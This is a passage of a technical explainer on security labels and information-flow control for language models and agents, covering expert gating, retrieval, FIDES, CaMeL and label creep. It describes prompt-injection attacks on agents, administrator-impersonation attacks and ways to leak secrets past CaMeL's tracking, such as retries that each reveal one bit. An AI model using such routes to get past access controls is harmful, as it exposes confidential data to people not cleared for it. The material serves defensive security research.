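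For example, suppose a user may access domains A, B and C but not X. The vectors for A, B and C point at 0°, 30° and 60°, and the user's text points at 20°. A standard clustering method sorts the four domains into two groups that are as tight as possible.

| Direction of X | Clusters | Centers without X | Center nearest the text | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, like A | {A, X} and {B, C} | 0° and 45° | 0° | A |
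| 60°, like C | {A, B} and {C, X} | 15° and 60° | 15° | A and B |

Only X has changed, and the user isn't allowed to access it. But expert B contributes to only one of the two answers, so the answer's probabilities can differ, which violates the definition.

The leak is small, since a user would learn at most something about the subject matter of a forbidden domain. But the design is meant to guarantee zero leakage, and the leak is easy to avoid. The developers could choose fixed reference points from public text and assign each domain to the nearest one, so that a domain's cluster would depend on that domain alone. They could also use gate-pairwise, which was slightly more accurate than gate-cluster and took 0.16 seconds to rank 10,000 domains. It becomes impractical only at much larger scales, such as a million domains, which it takes 17 seconds to rank.

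### What the choice of experts reveals to later readers

Noninterference protects the person who asks the question. The label must also protect against whoever receives the answer next. Even gate-pairwise has an effect here that the inheritance formula leaves out if it includes only the experts that ran.

Suppose a user may access domains A, B and C, and the gate runs only one expert. The user's text has a similarity of 0.80 with A, 0.70 with B and 0.10 with C. A holds 1,000 training samples and B holds 3,000. If C is almost empty, the scores are

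A: 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90
B: 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.00

and expert B writes the answer. If C holds 36,000 samples instead, the shares of A and B shrink to 0.025 and 0.075. Their scores become 0.81 and 0.73, C scores 0.46, and expert A writes the answer. Domain C never contributes a word, but its size decides which of the other two does.

This is an implicit flow. The user who asked may see all three domains, so nothing has leaked yet. If the user forwards the answer to a colleague cleared only for A, the colleague receives text that depended on B and C. For an answer that may travel, the label must therefore include every domain the gate compared:

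L(output) = L(p) ⊔ L(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(dₘ), taken over all the permitted domains, with a public base model and no other context.

For a user with broad access, this can be as strict as the user's entire clearance, which worsens the over-labeling discussed later.

A single choice of three experts from 50 can reveal only about 14 bits at most, because there are 19,600 possible choices. That is less than two characters of ordinary computer text. The limit applies when the system averages the experts' outputs. Merging their parameters can reveal more, because the gate's scores, which depend on all the permitted domains, also set the proportions of the mixture. An organization might reasonably decide to ignore 14 bits, but it should base that decision on how much leakage it can accept, not on the join rule.

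The stricter alternative is to restrict the domains before the gate runs. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user with access to A, B and C who is writing to someone with access only to A and B. The user sets up the model with only the modules for A and B. Since C is excluded even from the comparison, the answer needs only the labels of A and B.

### The same problem in document search

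Tiwari and colleagues leave document retrieval aside because existing access controls can largely handle it. But forbidden documents can still affect the ranking even if a search program removes them before ranking the rest.

Keyword search often gives more weight to rare words. If the program counts words across the whole store, a thousand forbidden documents about a merger make "merger" a common word and change how the permitted documents are ranked. Many vector search systems also group all stored documents into clusters beforehand and search only the nearest clusters, which repeats the flaw in gate-cluster. To prevent this, the word counts and clusters must come only from permitted or public documents.

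A search result depends on every document the program ranked, including those it didn't return. Suppose the chemist who works on both of the laboratory's projects asks a question, and the search program ranks documents from both A and B but returns only a memo from A. If a document from B had matched better, the program would have returned it instead. A colleague on project A who sees an answer based on the memo can therefore infer that B held nothing closer to the question. To label the answer {A} without this leak, the system would have to search only A's documents and public ones.

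### Whether the separation is structural or learned

Later systems also keep private data in separate modules, but they differ in how they stop unauthorized users from reaching it. Some leave the private module out of the calculation for those users, while others rely on something a network learned.

SecureLLM is the clearest example of structural separation. Alabdulkareem and colleagues train one low-rank adapter on each silo, their term for a separately protected collection, and connect a user's model only to the permitted adapters. No prompt can extract the other silos' contents because the model never had them. SecureLLM runs every permitted adapter, without a gate, and keeps the highest score any of them gives each token, so the answer's label is the join of all the permitted silos' labels.

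The combined model's usefulness is less certain. Alabdulkareem and colleagues had it translate questions into database queries, including questions that needed information from two or three silos. They scored each query by the number of edits needed to correct it, divided by the size of the correct query. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.35 for an insecure model trained on all three silos but on no questions that combined them. They don't report how many of SecureLLM's queries returned the right data. The insecure model got almost none of the combined questions exactly right despite its fairly low edit scores, so a low score doesn't mean that a query works.

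*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, which also stores private data in separate adapters on a frozen model but uses a trained gate to choose between them. An authorized user's prompt begins with a secret key, which the model processes as a single special token. The gate, a small network, selects an adapter based on the model's internal state at that token. Without a valid key, it should select a "defended" adapter, trained on a version of the data with names and other personal details masked.

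The gate was right every time in testing. In this kind of model, the internal state at a token depends only on that token and those before it, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the gate, and its decision in effect depends on one token. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary, and only the key opened the private adapter. That comes close to a proof for the gate they tested, but a gate retrained for a new key would need the same check. An ordinary lookup table could match keys to adapters without any training.

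LOCKET would not satisfy noninterference even with a perfect gate, because the defended adapter also learned from private documents. When developers had only masked the personal details, an attacker without a key could tell better than chance whether a given document had been in the training data. The attack scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The score fell to 0.50 when developers trained the defended adapter with differential privacy instead.

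Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, control access to private experts outside the learned gate. They added these experts to two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights. A trusted program outside the prompt indicates whether the user has access. If the user doesn't, the system removes the private experts from the list before the gate ranks the experts. No private expert ran in any of 96 test cases where access should have been denied, including attempts to impersonate an administrator.

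They also tested a low-rank adapter with a software switch. Over 200 test questions, parts of the adapter ran 1,225 times with the switch off, compared with almost 2.9 million times with it on. The inheritance formula omits adapters that are off, so a system that relies on it has to verify that they didn't run. Huang and Singh's guarantee also doesn't prevent an authorized user from copying an answer to someone else, so the answer still needs a label.

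Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, falls between structural and learned separation. It trains removable modules alongside the shared part of the model from the start. Each batch of restricted text always changes the matching module and, with some probability (one half in the 800-million-weight model), the shared part too. The shared part therefore needs the join of all the labels, even with every module removed. Setting the probability to zero would not fully fix this, because GRAM also switches on random modules during training on ordinary text, which makes the changes to the shared part depend on what those modules have learned.

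GRAM has an advantage over separate adapters when the labels on the training data are incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and compared how well each method suppressed a restricted subject. Separate adapters left the model as capable in the subject as an ordinary model given 85% of the training. GRAM reduced that to 60%. With separate adapters, a restricted file without a label goes into the shared model, so the guarantee of structural separation covers only files that are correctly labeled.

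### Steering a shared model instead

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the restricted information to one model, instead of storing it in separate modules, and changes how the model uses it. The researchers found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its internal state in a small number of consistent directions. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 17 of 4,096 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and, for each permission level, an adjustment along them, which it applies while the model writes.

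Sun and colleagues tested this on medical-system records with four user roles and four permission levels for each. The context often contained restricted details, and unprotected models disclosed some of them in about 97% of answers. The better version of PERMIT cut this to 0.0% on Llama and 2.5% on a Qwen model, while the other version cut it to 0.1% and 11.0%. When attackers told the Llama model to act as if they were administrators, the better version leaked in 1.0% of cases. Similar impersonation attacks succeeded 8 to 10% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' related method, which came from the same research group.

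These results are much better than stating the rules in the prompt, which left leakage at 9.0% on Llama and 42.2% on Qwen. PERMIT can also hide individual fields within a record, which modules trained on whole compartments cannot do. But Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and zero leakage on a set of test questions doesn't establish noninterference. The restricted details still enter the calculation of every answer, so under the join rule the answer keeps their label. An organization that shows the answer to a less-cleared reader is trusting the steering to have removed those details.

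## Tracking labels through an agent's messages and tool calls

An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task by requesting tools. Tools are functions that the program can run, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The program sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the model replies by requesting a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. If the model replies with ordinary text, the program shows the text to the user and stops.

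For a single answer, a system can usually collect the labels of all the inputs before the model runs. An agent's inputs arrive one at a time, and each result stays in the context and can affect every later step, so the system has to update the label as it goes. An agent can also send output to people other than the user. The laboratory's chemist may be cleared for everything her agent reads, but the agent could post some of it in a channel that her colleagues read. The system therefore has to check every tool call as well as the user's clearance.

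### Labels and checks in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent design that updates and checks labels at every step. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in an email or a web page. Each label therefore has a secrecy part, which is the set of people who may read the data, and an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted. As before, a join keeps only the readers that all the inputs share, and the result is untrusted if any input was.

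In the simplest version, the labels move as follows:

1. The user's request and the operator's instructions normally start as trusted and public.
2. When the program queries the model, the reply takes the join of the labels of all the messages in the conversation.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the program checks the labels of the call and its arguments against that tool's policy, and refuses the call if they fail.
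4. The tool's result takes the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote gets the same label, so a note that the agent saves and later reopens is still labeled.

A tool call's result can have one label or a separate label for each field. For example, an email's date might be trusted while its text is not.

FIDES has two basic policies. The integrity policy allows an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows a tool call to send data only if the data's label permits everyone who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat, to see the data.

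The confidentiality policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. An attacker's email could make the agent send the wrong file, but only to people who are allowed to read it. The integrity policy alone would let confidential data go to anyone, as long as the decision to send it came from trusted inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES and a later system, and required tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two policies. That makes sense for an office assistant whose user is free to share her own email. A multilevel system doesn't leave that choice to the user, so it would need the confidentiality policy on every tool that sends data.

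### One email task with two planners

The planner is the part of the program that decides what the model sees and what to do with its replies. An example from Costa and colleagues, with a second step and some labels added, shows how much the choice of planner matters.

The chemist's three latest emails came from an outside supplier, who also sent them to her colleague Ravi. The emails are untrusted, and only the supplier, the chemist and Ravi may read them. She asks her agent to send the emails to Ravi on Slack, a workplace chat program, and then to post the word "Forwarded" in a channel that all 40 staff can read. The policy for sending a message requires that the call and the choice of recipient be trusted, and that everyone in the channel be allowed to read the message.

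A basic planner adds the emails to the conversation. The whole conversation is now untrusted and has three permitted readers, and everything the model writes afterward gets the same label. The program blocks the model from sending the emails to Ravi, because an instruction hidden in one of them might have prompted the request. If the emails had been trusted, the program would have sent them to Ravi but still blocked the model from posting "Forwarded". That word contains nothing from the emails, but it has their label, and at least 37 of the 40 staff are not permitted readers.

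FIDES compares the emails' label with the conversation's label before adding anything. Since the emails' label is stricter, FIDES stores their text in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation. The model then requests

`send_message(to=Ravi, message=#read_emails_0)`

and the program replaces the variable's name with the emails just before the call. The call and the recipient are trusted, because they came from a conversation that contained only the chemist's request. The message is untrusted, which the policy allows, and Ravi is one of its permitted readers.

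| Step | Conversation's label, basic planner | Outcome | Conversation's label, FIDES | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | untrusted, 3 readers | allowed | trusted, public | allowed |
| Send them to Ravi | untrusted, 3 readers | refused | trusted, public | allowed |
| Post "Forwarded" to all staff | untrusted, 3 readers | refused | trusted, public | allowed |

Under the fourth rule, even Slack's delivery confirmation would inherit the emails' label, so FIDES would hide that too. FIDES leaves results visible if they don't raise the conversation's label.

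When a task requires more than passing data along, such as sending Ravi a summary of the emails, the planner can give the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the conversation and the emails. An instruction in an email could still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the second model to leave it empty, but it could not change who receives the summary. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern".

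In other tasks, the planner's next step depends on a variable's contents. For example, the chemist may ask the agent to create a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The planner can read the variable containing the email, which raises the conversation's label for the rest of the task. It can instead get a yes-or-no answer from the second model. A policy may be more lenient with this answer because it carries so little information.

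### What explicit secrecy leaves open

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one run of the agent and write g for the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public part, whenever d₁ and d₂ have the same public part,

where d₁ is the stored data at the start of the run and d₂ is any alternative. In other words, if the agent made exactly the same calls on different confidential data, someone who saw only public data could not tell the difference. Noninterference also covers the possibility that different confidential data would have led to different calls.

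For example, suppose an agent stores two public web pages in variables, reads a confidential email, and uses what the email says to choose which page to post in a public channel. The confidentiality policy checks only the page's label, which is public, so the program allows the call. Anyone who knows how the agent chooses can learn something about the email from which page it posted. This is an implicit flow, like the one in Denning's two-line program.

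Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be too restrictive, because once an agent had called any tool that can read confidential data, the system would essentially have to block every tool that can write public data. This would apply the Bell-LaPadula ban on writing down to the agent as a whole. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, have also settled for explicit secrecy.

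The leak can be small for a short task. Choosing one of 16 tools conveys at most four bits, so the choice of tool in ten visible calls can convey up to 40 bits, or about five characters of text. That is enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead, and an agent that runs for longer can reveal more. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of calls or the size of network messages, and it depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

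### How many tasks the agents complete

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with prompt injections that try to hijack the agent. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the planners completed the following percentages of tasks:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
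|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that, with checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that made better use of variables. The basic planner did better on travel tasks because many of them use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted conversation.

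Variables can also reduce task completion, since models sometimes confuse them or fail to use the second model when they should. With checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's with o1, and 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o. Many of the other failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy prevents.

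With checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. These tests are better evidence about integrity than about secrecy, because FIDES was set to hide data in variables only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential. An organization that also hid confidential data would probably see different completion rates.

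Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, later argued that such comparisons understate the value of labels. Agents without labels usually ask the user to approve every action with consequences, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only when a check fails. The researchers counted the approvals each agent would need, assuming that the user always agreed. With GPT-5, the results were:

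| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, shows the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. The model can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for confidential data, because whether someone may release private information depends too much on the situation. The extra planning raises the cost. An office task with GPT-4o averaged 1.0 cent with the basic labeled agent,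 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia.

### Following values through a program in CaMeL

FIDES gives the conversation a single label because the model reads all of it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels individual values instead. One model turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, whenever a step must interpret untrusted text. The first model never receives the results.

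Each value in CaMeL has a record of where its data came from and who may receive it. The interpreter tracks which values each new value depends on. Each tool has its own policy for the values it accepts. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), these policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot. But security then depends on every tool's policy being correct.

Because the plan is a program with visible branches, CaMeL can also catch some implicit flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails an outsider only if an account balance is above a threshold. Even though the email's text doesn't include the balance, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on the balance.

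Garby and colleagues also found two ways around this tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program actually changes the variable, so a version of Fenton's program from the 1970s can copy a secret into a variable that is still labeled public. The second leak comes from code outside the interpreter that retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the outcome then reveals one bit of it. CaMeL doesn't track the retries, so an attacker could repeat the process until they had the whole secret.

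LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A computer-checked proof shows that all programs in the language satisfy a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. A program can explicitly endorse untrusted data without weakening the confidentiality guarantee.

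On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL with CaMeL's checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. The LLMbda agent also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results weaken the argument that noninterference makes agents useless, although banking is only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

Even with newer models, agents complete fewer tasks when the checks are on. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with the paper's own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its checks off and 4 to 6 with them on, while ELBA completed 14 to 18 with checks off and 8 to 10 with them on. ELBA did better with checks on partly because it lets the agent read data before deciding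 what to do, whereas CaMeL writes its program before seeing any data.

All four models resisted every standard attack in the benchmark even with the checks off, so those attacks no longer show whether labels help. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case in which any part of ELBA that read an attacker's instructions followed them. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded with the checks off, and none did with the checks on.

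### Labels passed between agents

Large tasks often involve several agents that send one another messages. Under the join rule, an agent that receives a message takes the join of its own label and the message's label. If the agent keeps what it learned in memory, its label never decreases.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread through groups of agents, without running any language models. Most of the simulations had five working agents, tasks of 20 tool calls, and two labels, low and high. The paper measures the share of calls that either brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent's label had risen.

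The arrangement of the agents made a moderate difference. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with sending results directly to the agents that needed them. A hierarchy raised it by 4 points and a ring by 3. An agent that relays one sensitive message attaches the high label to everything it sends afterward. Linking every agent to every other avoided the extra spread but created more links to monitor (10 for five agents, 190 for 20). Using more agents also reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but no arrangement eliminated it.

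The simulation assumes that a coordinator takes on the label of everything it relays. A coordinator could avoid much of this accumulation by passing along variables without opening them, as FIDES does. ELBA similarly lets an agent hand sensitive data to a subagent, whose label rises as it reads. The result comes back sealed, with its label attached, and the first agent's label rises only if it opens the result. Unlike the second model in FIDES, the subagent can use tools, because the program checks each call against the subagent's label.

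An agent also has to keep the labels on data it stores. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives an instruction to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number and has lost its label, nothing marks the number as untrusted. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. With SPA's checks on, no attacks succeeded on the standard AgentDojo tasks, but the completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside data.

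A label's restrictions can also disappear between systems that each work correctly. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The agent's software turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the permission correctly, but it has no record of which recipient or summary the user approved, so it would also deliver to Bob.

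Researchers have begun to address parts of this problem. According to the survey, SPIDES carries labels from web page elements to checks on clicking and typing, and multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Zhou and Zhang still list several open problems. For example, when one agent summarizes its findings for another, the summary may no longer show which source supported a statement or who approved an action.

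One proposal is to give each tool a description of the data it can send and who can receive it, so that the system can compare the description with the user's policy before running the tool. Someone has to keep these descriptions up to date. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, its name and arguments may stay the same, and a check based on the old description would miss the new recipient.

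## Why outputs end up labeled too high

The join can raise a label but never lower it, so labels drift toward the top of the lattice regardless of what the answers contain. Computer scientists call this label creep, and an early time-sharing system had this problem several years before Denning published the lattice model.

### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system for IBM mainframes that ran at several locations in the Pentagon. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, explained in 1969 how it chose labels for the files that users created. Automatic labeling was controversial. Operations staff feared that it would classify too many files too high, and security officers feared that it would classify too many too low. Weissman reasoned that people make most new files out of existing ones, so ADEPT-50 gave each new file the join of the labels of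 every file the user had opened since logging in. The running total started at the lowest label and changed each time the user opened a file:

new mark = old mark ⊔ label of the file just opened.

Weissman called this total the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how high the water rose in a bathtub.

Suppose an analyst using ADEPT-50 read a Secret file in the morning and typed up a lunch schedule that afternoon in the same session. The system would have labeled the schedule Secret. Weissman acknowledged that the method rarely set a label too low but tended to set it too high for files created late in a session. Starting the schedule before opening the Secret file would not have helped if the analyst closed the schedule afterward, because ADEPT-50 updated a new file's label when the user closed it. The analyst could lower the session's high-water mark only by logging out and starting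 again.

ADEPT-50 did not change the labels of existing files. A common illustration of the high-water mark assumes a harsher version, in which opening a file also raises that file's label to the mark. When someone writing a Confidential report checks a spelling in a shared Unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when someone uses it for a Secret report, and Top Secret when someone uses it for a Top Secret intelligence briefing. After that, only people with Top Secret clearances can use the dictionary, even though its contents have not changed.

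A file of notes shared by several agents can end up labeled too high, as the dictionary did. If each agent rewrites the file after a task, the file takes on the label of whichever agent wrote last, and the next agent to read it picks up that label. Starting a new conversation resets the context, much as logging out did on ADEPT-50, but it doesn't reset the notes.

Current systems still use versions of the high-water mark. Zhou and colleagues' agent system, ELBA, keeps a "current label" that sums up everything the agent has observed. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent design in which a run's label can only become stricter, and only a finite number of times. With four levels and eight compartments, the limit is 11 increases, three for the levels and eight for the compartments. After that, the agent can read anything without changing its label, but it can send its output only to people with the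 highest clearance and access to every compartment.

### System high

An organization can also start with everything at the highest level instead of letting labels rise gradually. In "system high" operation, every computer on a network protects all its data at the level required for the most sensitive data on the network. *Security, Continued*, apparently part of a US military training manual, says that users must be cleared for everything on such a system, even if they don't have a need to know all of it. The Pentagon's command and control system worked in much this way, admitting only people with Top Secret clearances.

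System high is simple and safe because the computer never has to distinguish one label from another, but it makes information harder to release. An Unclassified weather report on a Secret system is treated as Secret until a person reviews it and approves its release. A language model trained on all of an organization's files is also system high, because everything it writes has at least the label of its weights.

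### How quickly labels rise

A few restricted documents can restrict most of a system's answers. Suppose a fraction p of the documents in a store are restricted and each answer draws on n of them, chosen independently. An answer escapes restriction only if all n documents do, so

share of answers restricted = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Documents per answer | 1% of store restricted | 5% restricted | 10% restricted |
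|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |

If 5% of documents are restricted and the context holds 20 documents, 64% of answers are restricted. Suppose the user asks two more questions in the same conversation, and the system retrieves 20 new documents for each. Because the earlier documents stay in the context, the second answer depends on 40 documents and the third on 60, and the share of answers that are restricted rises to 87% and then 95%.

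Labels rise faster when users save answers in the same store as the source documents. Suppose one document in ten is a saved answer, and 64% of those answers are restricted. The restricted share of the store rises from 5% to 11%, and the restricted share of new answers rises from 64% to 90%, even though nobody has added a new secret.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A search for salary bands mostly finds restricted payroll files, while a search for the holiday calendar mostly finds public ones. If the 20 documents for a question were always all restricted or all unrestricted, only 5% of answers would be restricted. The real share is probably between 5% and 64%, and an organization could find its own figure by computing the labels for a sample of past questions.

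Compartments shrink the readership in a similar way. If half of all readers hold any given compartment, independently of the others, then only (1/2)ᵏ of them can read an answer with k compartments. That is about 6% of readers for four compartments and about one in a thousand for ten. More readers remain if the same senior people hold most compartments, and none remain if the organization forbids anyone to hold two of the answer's compartments at once.

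The order of an agent's steps also matters. Suppose one of its 20 tool calls brings in sensitive data and is equally likely to come at any point. That call and all later ones get the high label, an average of 10.5 calls, or just over half. With four such calls, the average rises to 16.8, or 84%. An agent can reduce this number by leaving its sensitive reading until last, but many tasks require it to read first and act afterward.

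Simulations by Gregory and colleagues showed that dividing the work among several agents lowers these figures. The researchers compared each arrangement with an ideal one that directly connected only the agents that had to share results. The gap grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 calls, even when only one call was sensitive. They concluded that good design can slow label creep but that organizations will also need some way to lower labels.

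### Inputs the model never used

Output labels are too high partly because they count inputs that had no effect on the answer. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common these inputs are in prompts from open-source programs. Such prompts typically contain placeholders, which the program fills with a user's question, a retrieved document or some other value. Across four open models, 12 to 14% of the placeholders left no visible trace in the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. Three commercial language models judged each case by majority vote.

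The figure could be higher for document search, because a search program may add 20 documents in case one is useful, whereas programmers put each placeholder in a prompt for a reason. Xu and colleagues also could not record what real users typed, so they had a language model invent a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code.

A different kind of test gave a similar figure. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) paired trustworthy news articles with untrustworthy ones on the same subject and had GPT-4 write questions about them. In one pair, about a price cut on iPads, the trustworthy article reported a new red iPhone and the untrustworthy one listed five invented fruit colors. A question about the red phone needs only the trustworthy article, but conservative propagation labels the answer untrusted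 because both articles are in the context. The label was too strict in this way for 647 of the 3,465 questions, or 19%.

The two studies count slightly different things. Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether an article was necessary, so their 647 questions may include some where the model used the untrusted article but didn't need it. The 19% is also not an estimate for an ordinary office, because their labels marked trust rather than secrecy and they built the questions to test a method of lowering labels.

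*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES wrongly flagged a flow in 94 (67%) of 140 test scenarios designed so that nothing from a source reached the destination. This false-alarm rate covers only cases with no flow to find, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the model uses most of its inputs.

Suppose a system could identify every unused input and drop its label. If 13% of inputs are unused and restricted documents are no more likely than others to be among them, the share of restricted answers in the 20-document example would fall from 64% to 59%. Even if the model ignored half the documents, 40% of answers would still be restricted. Most of the excess must therefore come from something other than unused inputs.

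### Harmless content from restricted sources

A model can use a restricted document without repeating anything sensitive. The memo from the laboratory's project B might spell out a common abbreviation or give a client's postal address that is also on the client's website. Even if the model takes only such details from the memo, its answer is labeled Confidential {B}. The same thing happened to the word "Forwarded" in the chemist's email task.

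Tracing influence doesn't help here, because the document did influence the answer. Xu and colleagues count a placeholder as used even if it determined only the format of the output. To release the answer, someone has to judge whether its content is harmless, and that judgment depends on what readers already know as well as on where the text came from.

### Labels on whole documents and modules

Labels often restrict far more text than intended. ADEPT-50 labeled whole files, although Weissman knew of designs that controlled access to parts of files. Suppose each document in an archive has 50 paragraphs, and each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of being restricted. About 39% of documents then contain at least one restricted paragraph, so a system that labels whole documents restricts about 39% of the archive to protect 1% of it.

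Adapters and experts make this worse because each one combines many documents. An adapter trained on 200 paragraphs from the same archive has an 87% chance of being restricted, and it can't be split into passages afterward the way a document can.

Landwehr listed finer labels as a potential benefit of computers, which could keep a separate label on each section of a document and enforce it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), how large the labeled pieces of text in a language model's context should be is an open question.

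Missing labels have a similar effect. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled documents the strictest label, which is safe. But if 2% of the documents in a store are unlabeled and each answer draws on 20 documents, about a third of answers will get the highest label in the lattice because at least one of their sources had no label.

### The floor set by the base model

Every answer depends on the base weights, so its label must be at least as high as theirs. If developers trained the weights on one Confidential {A} file, even the answer to "At what temperature does water boil?" is labeled Confidential {A}. In the 20-document example, the share of restricted answers rises from 64% to 100%, and searching fewer documents doesn't lower it.

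Other permanent inputs can set the same kind of floor. If the operator's instructions include a Confidential list of unannounced products, every answer is at least Confidential, even if it has nothing to do with products. An adapter that the operator never turns off also keeps every answer at or above the adapter's own label. These inputs are easier to fix than the base weights, since the operator can delete the list or unload the adapter. For the base weights, the organization must retrain the model without the restricted files or have an authorized person approve the release of its answers.

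### What over-labeling costs

The most immediate effect of over-labeling is that the system needlessly blocks work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists following outside documentation and releasing selected sensitive information as legitimate tasks that conservative rules can prevent. An agent may need to send a customer one figure from an internal file, for example. In the Slack tests described earlier, turning on CaMeL's checks cut the number of tasks it completed by more than half. Some of those refusals were correct under the policy, so over-labeling accounts for only part of the drop.

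Formal security models usually err toward blocking too much, which Landwehr called the safe side to err on. But he also warned that a system with overly restrictive rules may be unacceptable to its intended users.

People who need to get work done then look for ways to lower the labels. Landwehr expected this of the high-water mark, writing that routine overclassification would probably lead to routine downgrading, and that mistakes or deliberate leaks would be harder to spot among so many legitimate requests. Suppose 5 answers in 100 contain restricted information, and the system restricts those 5 and 59 others. A reviewer who receives requests to downgrade all 64 should approve 59 of them. After a few weeks of approving more than nine requests in ten, the reviewer may well stop reading them closely. The requests that should be refused look like the others, so the reviewer could then approve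 them too and release the information the labels were meant to protect.

It also makes the labels less informative. In the same example, an answer labeled restricted has an 8% chance of containing restricted information. If the system restricts 95 answers out of 100, the chance is 5.3%, barely more than the 5% a reader would assume without a label. Readers who ignore such a label because they think the content is harmless are usually right, which makes it harder to persuade anyone to respect the label when the content is sensitive.

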